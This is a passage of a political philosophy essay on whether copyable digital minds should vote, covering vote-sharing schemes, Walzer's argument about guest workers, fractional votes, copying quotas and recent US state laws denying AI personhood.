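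The rule also fails if people who want the same result can share the cost, as companies that would benefit from a tax cut might. Wagman and Conitzer designed another rule to withstand such coalitions, but it often picks the less popular option. If *c* is 0.1 and each option has between one-third and two-thirds support, it does so at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate.

Digital minds raise a further problem because a copy might pay for itself. Shulman and Bostrom expect companies to keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to cover the cost. A copy that earns money could give its maker a vote for free, or even at a profit. If *c* is zero, the best rule is again the coin toss.

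### Where the comparison with false names fails

The theory of false names assumes that one person with one set of interests casts all the extra votes. Each copy in the imagined state may be a real person who will live under the laws they vote for. An election office that checked the copies' identities would find a million distinct voters, each with one registration.

Which voting rule is best depends partly on whether copies are people. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that if everyone has an equal stake in the result, majority rule satisfies the most people. If a million copies are a million people, that is a reason to count all their votes. A rule that ignores every vote after the first on each side protects an online poll from cheats, but among real people it gives one person's wishes the same weight as a hundred people's.

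It is also unclear who gains from the copying. In the theory, whoever casts the extra votes benefits from them. But when Schwitzgebel's Shriya duplicates herself, she may want help with a newborn, and the extra vote belongs to a duplicate who will soon have her own opinions. When a company makes the copies, it is neither the original mind nor one of the voters. Conitzer's theorem does show that no way of counting ballots can solve the problem if it ignores where the voters came from. The community has to control who gets a ballot, make new voters expensive to create, or record who copied whom.

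### Sharing one vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom's idea that people might share their voting power with their copies depends on such a record. If Shriya splits in two, each of them has half a vote. If one of them splits again, the resulting two have a quarter each. A million copies of one mind have one vote between them, and the thousand minds in the growth example still have a thousand votes after 18 months. Copying then changes an election only if some copies come to vote differently than the original would have.

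Dividing one vote among all of a mind's copies avoids Conitzer's theorem, which covers only rules that ignore who cast each vote. It lets humans keep majority rule among themselves and removes the electoral reason for copying. But it may be unfair to a copy who has become a quite different person. If every copy split in two once a year, each would have about a millionth of a vote after 20 years. The state would also have to decide what happened to a dead copy's share. If it went to the surviving copies, they could gain from the death of one who disagreed with them.

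The bigger weakness of vote sharing is that a company could design a million new minds with different memories, names and personalities, who all wanted lower company taxes. None would be a duplicate, so each would have a whole vote.

The state could extend vote sharing to minds that closely resemble one another, but it would have to decide how similar they must be. Schwitzgebel notes that makers could add variation to duplicates, either randomly or deliberately, which would blur the line between copying a mind and creating a new one. A company could vary everything except its minds' politics, just enough that they no longer had to share a vote. If the state tested political opinions directly, it would be reducing people's votes because they agreed with each other.

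Makers could instead share their own votes with every mind they create, copied or not. A company has no vote, so the minds it creates would get none. That would stop the scheme in the imagined state, but it would also leave Emma without a vote, however independent she became. Shriya and Alaleh would have to give part of their votes to their child, which no human parents have to do.

Vote sharing might still make it more expensive to manufacture votes. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey observed that training a system currently costs far more than running it, so anyone who could train a digital mind could probably run many copies. If each additional voter required a separate training run, a million votes would be prohibitively expensive. But slightly altering an existing mind is much cheaper, so the protection would depend on how reliably a test could distinguish altered copies from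 new minds.

### Minds without a definite number

All these calculations start with a count of minds, but a definite count may not always exist. In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" assumes people are separate and easy to count. This assumption rarely fails for humans, but an artificial person might split into many equivalent copies, merge them back into one, or merge with other systems. They doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains or how many votes it should have. They think it could still have valid claims on society, and that political philosophers will need new principles to decide what those claims are.

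A mind that could merge as well as split would make election fraud much easier. It could split into a thousand copies the day before an election, have each one vote, and merge them the day after, so it wouldn't have to maintain them. A waiting period would prevent this if the law required each voter to have existed separately throughout. But some minds might split every morning to do fifty jobs and merge every night to share what they had learned. None of the fifty would have existed separately for more than a day, so the rule would have to treat them as one voter or as none.

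Vote sharing handles this case better than a headcount. If a mind starts with one vote, its fifty parts share that vote in the morning, and the mind still has one vote at night. Nobody has to decide whether the fifty are different people. If Shriya merged with Alaleh, the merged mind could keep both votes, so neither would lose a vote. But one mind would then have two votes, and a mind formed from a thousand others would have a thousand.

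The first votes would be harder to allocate. One participant in Caviola and Saad's survey thought it plausible that today's language models have small amounts of experience spread across a great many brief moments. Another suggested that a company's data centres might together have a single experience. The same machines could therefore contain an enormous number of candidates for the vote on the first view and only one on the second.

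A legislature could by law give one vote to each registered system. The owner would then decide how many systems to register, and could divide one large system into a thousand small ones before the deadline.

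## Limiting votes, limiting copying or limiting creation

A state that fears being outvoted by digital minds could deny them the vote. The company in the imagined state could then make as many copies as it liked, but none of them could vote for its tax cut. If denying digital minds the vote is enough to protect elections, the state does not also need to limit copying or creation for that purpose.

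### Withholding the vote

Banning digital minds from voting has advantages. Election officials would only have to check that each applicant was human, without knowing how many minds were running on a company's computers. The ban would not require switching anyone off, and a legislature could lift it if it turned out to be a mistake.

Schwitzgebel suggests "patchy rights" for AI systems that may or may not be persons, meaning full rights in some areas of life and none in others. Lawmakers would grant a right if withholding it would badly hurt the AI system and granting it would pose little risk to humans. He thinks lawmakers could more easily defend withholding votes and reproduction than withholding free speech, travel or protection from assault and murder. But he concedes that if these systems are persons, patchy rights would make them second-class citizens.

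A ban on voting by digital minds would leave politicians with no electoral reason to care about any of them. If only one digital mind lost its vote, it would live under much the same laws as before, because one vote almost never changes the result in an electorate of millions. A ban removes all their votes at once. If a party then proposed to let owners delete digital workers without notice, the workers could object, but they could not threaten to vote for someone else.

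Banning digital minds from voting would not fully protect human control of elections either, because a million copies could still telephone a million human voters to try to persuade them.

### Walzer on guest workers

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1983 that a democracy may not keep a permanent class of workers without political rights. He was writing about the guest workers that countries such as West Germany and Switzerland had recruited for jobs their own citizens no longer wanted. Typically, a worker came for a fixed period on a contract with one employer and had to leave if the job ended. Many lived in barracks without their families. Walzer compared them to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who had to help defend the city but could not vote, nor could their descendants.

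Walzer thought guest workers needed a continuing say in government, even though they knew the terms when they came. He thought agreeing once was enough for a sale or a job contract, but not for political power, because a government keeps making new decisions about the people it rules. He also thought the lack of a vote helped to explain the workers' low wages and bad conditions, since they could not organise politically to improve them.

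Walzer argued that a society should either make the people who live and work in it citizens or not have admitted them at all, according to Pomona College's lecture notes *Who Is a Member?*. He did not conclude that a state must admit everyone who wants to come. He also allowed a state to set a waiting period and some qualifications for citizenship, as long as everyone could eventually meet them.

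Most of this argument is stronger for digital minds. A guest worker at least chose to come and had citizenship in another country. Emma, the AI whose company keeps her from developing political views, agreed to nothing before she was made, and she has no other country. If the company no longer wants her work, it can switch her off, whereas a guest worker would be sent home.

Bradley and Saad consider whether Emma's company could make up for her missing vote by appointing a welfare officer to defend her interests. They think she may well be owed something like this, but that it would be far from enough. Laws, markets and governments also shape her life, and the company cannot give her a voice in those. It might also sell her services in countries where she has no representation. Bradley and Saad are equally doubtful about asking for her consent, because the company would have shaped the mind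 that gave it, and could not have asked her permission to do so before she was able to answer.

Barry and Ferracioli reject Walzer's conclusion about humans. In *On the Rights of Temporary Migrants*, they argue that a temporary work programme can be permissible without offering permanent residence or citizenship, provided workers have certain essential protections. Such programmes can benefit the migrants and the countries they come from. If rich countries would admit far fewer people when they had to offer citizenship, requiring it could leave many poor people without a job abroad.

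*From Openness to Inclusion* criticises the habit of putting open borders ahead of equal membership for those admitted. But even someone who favours open borders for humans has less reason to accept unequal membership for digital minds than for migrants. A migrant who is turned away loses a wage they badly wanted, whereas a mind that is never made loses nothing, at least if never existing is not bad for a possible person. So a state cannot excuse making a million voteless minds by saying that the alternative would have been worse for them.

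People who think adding happy lives to the world is good in itself will disagree. They may prefer a billion contented minds without votes to a thousand with votes. But that reasoning would also permit breeding a contented human underclass, which few people would accept.

If Walzer is right, the fear of being outvoted does not justify banning digital minds from voting. A community unwilling to share power with many digital minds should limit how many come into being and offer citizenship to those that do. The same reasoning counts against limiting their numbers while permanently denying them votes, because the community could then no longer say that it needed the limit to treat them as equals.

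### Which digital minds could belong to the demos

Walzer's argument covers only beings with a claim to take part in politics. Being affected by a community's decisions or subject to its laws is not enough to establish that claim, since regulations affect chess programs too. A theorist also has to say what kind of interest counts and what a voter must be able to do.

The political theorist Robert Goodin treats being subject to the law as a purely formal matter of whether the law applies to someone. On that reading, an AI system would have to be a legal person, able to hold legal rights or duties, to pass this test for having a vote. Legislatures can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand did with a river, but they could also refuse the status to Emma. A statute saying she was not a person would remove her claim to a vote, so the test would not protect against the people whose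 power it was supposed to check.

A more demanding reading includes only those who can understand the law, obey it and judge whether it is legitimate. A mind with Emma's abilities could presumably do all three if her company let her. The company should not be able to cancel her claim to a vote by stopping her from thinking about politics. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and later required voters to pass literacy tests.

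Under the test of being affected, the interests that matter are usually those of beings with experiences, which would include a digital mind that could suffer but could not follow an election. Such a mind would need protection, much as an animal does, but a voting ban would not wrong it. The harder case is a system that reasons well about justice but feels nothing. *Artificial Persons* argues that such a system could be entitled to full political enfranchisement, while anyone who thinks votes exist to protect beings with experiences will say it has no claim to a vote.

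A voting ban is therefore enough for some digital minds. It is hardest to defend for minds like Emma's, which can both suffer under a law and understand it. Premise 2 of the outvoting argument is about those minds.

### Fractional votes for minds of uncertain standing

People may never agree on which group a particular system belongs to. Schwitzgebel considers giving such systems rights in proportion to the probability that they are persons. He imagines Billy, a system with a 15% chance of deserving the full rights of a person. Billy might get 15% of a vote. A rescue worker might save one human before six systems like Billy, but seven such systems before the human.

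If each copy in the imagined state had 15% of a vote, the company's million copies would have 150,000 votes. Its candidate was 300,000 votes behind among humans, so the candidate would still lose. The company could win by making more copies, but it would need just over two million instead of just over 300,000.

A fractional vote does much less against fast growth. If each digital mind had 15% of a vote, it would take 6.7 times as many of them to have the same voting power as they would with full votes. That is fewer than three doublings, so if the digital population doubled every year, the fraction would delay a digital majority by less than three years.

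The fraction is also almost certainly wrong. If Billy and a million others are the same kind of system, then either all of them are persons or none of them are. They should have a million votes or none, and a law that gives them 150,000 is badly mistaken in either case. The errors do not cancel out the way they might if 15% of the systems were persons and nobody knew which ones.

Choosing the number would be a political fight, because raising it from 15% to 30% would double the systems' votes. Expert opinion is only a rough guide. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that 582 AI researchers gave median estimates of a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. But these estimates are little help in judging whether Billy in particular has experiences, or whether he should vote.

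In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to ranking persons by how sentient they are, which they compare to a caste system. This objection does not quite apply to Schwitzgebel's scheme, because Billy's fraction measures other people's doubt about him, not his worth. They also think it insulting to make a being that seems able to reason about justice pass tests of its inner life before it can vote, and that objection does apply.

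Fractions can also benefit the wrong people. The US Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Enslaved people could not vote, so the fraction gave extra power to the states that enslaved them. Similarly, if a company chose Billy's opinions, giving Billy 15% of a vote would give the company that extra share.

Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend the scheme. He thinks patchy rights would be more workable, and that it would be better still not to create such debatable persons unless it is truly necessary. That is a reason to limit creation, but it has little to do with elections, because it applies even to the first such system, which could not outvote anyone. Bradley and Saad's case for delay is similar. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would make her treatment hard to justify.

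### What other limits protect, and whom they burden

Several proposals would protect humans from being outvoted while still giving at least some digital minds full votes, or would prevent the creation of digital minds that want votes.

| Proposal | What it mainly protects | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying quotas or bonds | Gradual change in the electorate | Companies, and minds that want to copy themselves |
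| Less political power for illegal copies | Elections against sponsors | The copies |
| Entrenched human rights or a human veto | Human lives, property and pensions | Digital majorities |
| Minds designed to support human privileges | The same things, through ordinary voting | The minds, if they cannot change their views |
| Humanlike design | Equal voting and existing institutions | Makers and customers who want fast copying |
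| No minds that want self-determination | Human control | People who want to create such minds |

#### Quotas and bonds

A copying quota directly limits how fast digital minds can multiply, and that speed is what makes them different from other newcomers. If the state capped new digital voters at 1% of the electorate a year, existing voters would have decades to argue with them before they became a majority. Requiring a bond for each new mind's upkeep would protect public budgets but would not keep existing voters from being outvoted.

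Who bears the burden of a quota depends on how its places are allocated. If makers could buy and sell places, the richest companies would choose most of the new voters. Giving each adult one place that they could not sell would let Shriya and Alaleh have a child while preventing the company from creating a million minds. The company would lose much less than Shriya and Alaleh would lose under a strict limit because, as Bradley and Saad point out, a company has no welfare for a new mind to improve.

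A quota that covered only minds with a claim to vote would also give companies a reason to make minds that fall just short of having such a claim, for instance by disabling their ability to think about politics, as Emma's company does. To prevent this, the quota would have to cover every mind that might matter morally, or come with a ban on disabling minds in this way.

Enforcement would burden everyone who owns a powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman think a society with digital minds would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run one, including privately owned machines. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then delete its other memories of the search. Someone would still have to check that the inspector had deleted those memories. But protecting digital minds from hidden abuse would require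 similar inspections, so an electoral rule would not be the only reason for them.

#### Copies made illegally

Some companies would break the quota. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to give illegally mass-produced copies less political power would discourage this, but it would penalize the copies for the companies' conduct. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not deny free schooling to children who had entered the country illegally, partly because the children were not responsible for their parents' conduct.

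A time limit would make the penalty much fairer. The company in the imagined state wanted to win one election. If its illegal copies could not vote until after the next two elections, the company would probably not get its tax cut, and the copies would not be second-class citizens forever. The state could also fine the company and make it pay to keep the copies running, since it might otherwise delete them as soon as it lost.

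#### Entrenched rights and vetoes

A constitution could instead let digital minds win elections but forbid them to do certain things, such as take away humans' homes or votes. A two-thirds rule for amendments would give little protection against a population that kept doubling. A stronger rule would require the separate consent of human voters. Belgium has a similar rule for certain laws, which need a majority in each of parliament's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking groups and two-thirds of all votes cast.

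A short list of protected rights would barely restrict digital voters, since a decent majority would not want to take away humans' homes anyway. A human veto over all legislation would take away nearly all their political power. Humans could become 1% of the population and still block any law, effectively ruling a voteless class. The second million digital minds, who want to cut pensions, are a harder case. Protecting pensions that people have already earned seems reasonable, but a permanent ban on changing the pension age would stop most of the people it affects from deciding an ordinary political question.

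Bostrom and Shulman think AI could make such guarantees extremely stable, because exact copies of a mind committed to the constitution could enforce it. They say these minds might enforce minority rights or tyrannical rule. They also warn against making too many permanent choices early. A guarantee that nobody can amend would protect the rights of the founders' descendants, but it would also preserve any mistakes the founders made.

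Entrenched rights do not prevent manufactured votes on ordinary matters. A company could use the votes of a million copies to win a tax cut without violating anyone's constitutional rights. Even a state with strong constitutional protections would therefore need a rule against sponsored copying.

#### Designing the voters

Shulman and Bostrom describe a supermajority of contented digital minds who would vote to keep humans safe, which would make a veto unnecessary. But if these minds are allowed to reflect on their values, they may decide that human privileges are unfair and vote to end them. Their makers could make the protection more reliable by preventing such reflection, but this would wrong the minds. Bradley and Saad argue that Emma should have the chance to reflect on her values and perhaps change them, and they point out that her company could instil those values only through a long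 and manipulative training process.

Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive about design, holding that giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong, although particular ways of doing it may be. They suggest, among other things, that makers should prefer minds whose wishes do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population, which is roughly what parents hope for when raising children. This seems acceptable if the minds can still disagree, but then it only makes a hostile majority less likely and does not rule it out.

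Schwitzgebel's Policy of Humanlike Design would shape a digital mind's way of life but not its opinions. Minds that matured slowly and had children at a human pace could have full votes from adulthood, so the policy satisfies Walzer's demand for equal citizenship. It would also avoid most of the problems of counting minds that split and merge. Its main drawback is economic, because a company could not copy one good engineer ten thousand times.

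However, somebody else could copy a mind that has no wish to copy itself, because it is still software. Humanlike design would therefore work only alongside a law against unauthorised copying and the inspections needed to enforce it. Even then, digital minds might become a majority after several generations, but nobody has a right to prevent that kind of slow change.

#### Minds that would not want a vote

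Caviola has written separately about digital minds that want to govern their own lives, unlike willing servants, who could have experiences but would be content to be property. Autonomous minds would object to being switched off and would ask for wages, rights and probably votes. He argues that humans might grant these requests out of sympathy and so lose control peacefully, even to minds that shared human values. People who fear this outcome, he writes, might consider limiting or prohibiting the creation of autonomous minds, but they would meet strong opposition. Many buyers might find a digital friend with no will of its own unconvincing, and people who uploaded their own minds would be unlikely to want to be servants.

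Forbidding only the minds that want self-determination would protect human control, but it would encourage companies to make willing servants instead. Walzer accepted that a guest worker may decline citizenship, but the choice has to be real, and a mind built never to want a vote has not made that choice. If such servants can suffer, this partial ban may be worse than making no digital minds at all.

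Caviola also suggests separate jurisdictions. Humans might keep political control of Earth while digital minds governed themselves elsewhere in the universe and visited or worked on Earth without voting there. Walzer similarly said that a human community too divided for a single citizenship must divide its territory. A digital visitor with its own government would be much more like Barry and Ferracioli's temporary migrant than Emma is.

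But the stronger side could abuse this arrangement. Between 1976 and 1981, South Africa's apartheid government declared four "homelands" independent and stripped millions of Black South Africans of their citizenship, even though many of them lived and worked in South African cities. A digital homeland would be the same kind of fraud if it existed only on paper while its citizens worked on human servers under human laws.

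#### Matching the limit to the danger

If the danger is a sponsor, the state can forbid mass copying for political gain and punish whoever ordered it. It has no reason to stop Shriya and Alaleh from having a child. If the danger is a sincere digital majority that grows very fast, the outvoting argument seems to support at most a general quota on new digital voters, with full citizenship for the minds within the quota.

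A ban on creating any digital mind needs some justification other than the fear of being outvoted. It might be the right policy if nobody could enforce a quota, because one undetected data centre could then produce a majority. But a ban would require much the same inspections, so a state that could enforce it could probably enforce a quota too.

### The exclusion laws

American legislators have so far taken a different approach, introducing bills in twelve states by September 2026 to deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious, or both. By then, four states had enacted laws against AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, more recently, Tennessee.

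AI was almost an afterthought in the earliest of these laws. Idaho's also covers environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects, and its supporters were mainly reacting to campaigns for animal rights and for the "rights of nature", meaning legal rights for rivers and forests. Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood. A later bill in Washington State, introduced after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river, listed AI alongside the weather and astronomical objects.

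More recent bills concentrate on AI. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett defended his bill by arguing that only humans bear the image of God. Alexander and Caviola quote him as saying that being able to speak would not make a donkey human. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that the Oklahoma House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It also reports that Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that he mentioned people who were trying to marry AI companions. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on their software.

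*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of all these bills, groups the main motives as religion, liability, child safety and opposition to the rights of nature, and does not include fear of being outvoted. The closest motive appears in North Dakota, where fears of digital systems replacing human government led to the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). The sponsor, Cole Christensen, said that AI had expanded in the past year in a way nobody could have anticipated (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023). But a government handing its decisions to software is a different problem from one losing an election to digital citizens. The exclusion laws are therefore weak evidence that the outvoting argument already influences legislators.

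The laws change little for now, since AI systems already had no legal rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons before a legislature does. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it interferes with the courts' powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

The laws are too broad a response to the outvoting argument, because they keep AI systems from voting by denying them every other right as well, including any right not to be mistreated that depends on being a person. They are also too narrow, because they don't limit how many minds a company may make. If minds like Emma's ever exist in these states, a company could lawfully run a billion of them, and none could own anything, sue anyone or vote. These conditions would be far harsher than those of the guest-worker programmes Walzer objected to.

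Alexander and Caviola also object on practical grounds. An advanced AI agent that owned property could lose it for breaking the law, which might give it a reason to behave. A blanket ban rules this out before anyone has studied whether it would work. They also suggest that voting might teach AI agents human norms of civic duty, which seems optimistic for the company's copies, since they would learn only that their side had won. But a ban on voting alone would still allow property rights, liability and protection from cruelty, none of which lets anyone win an election by copying.

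There may be no digital mind today with a good claim to vote, and if so, a voting ban wrongs nobody yet. But it would wrong a mind like Emma who came to live under it, so it should not be permanent. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, points out that none of the laws and bills he examined had an expiry date or required any review of the science. He suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a scientific advisory body such as the US National Academies should trigger a review.

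An expiry date on a ban on AI voting would do little good without a limit on copying. Suppose a state banned AI voting for ten years but let companies make as many minds as they liked. When the ban expired, legislators would face millions or billions of minds waiting to register, and human voters would almost certainly want the ban renewed. If a quota had limited copying from the start, the number waiting would be small enough for the state to let them vote.
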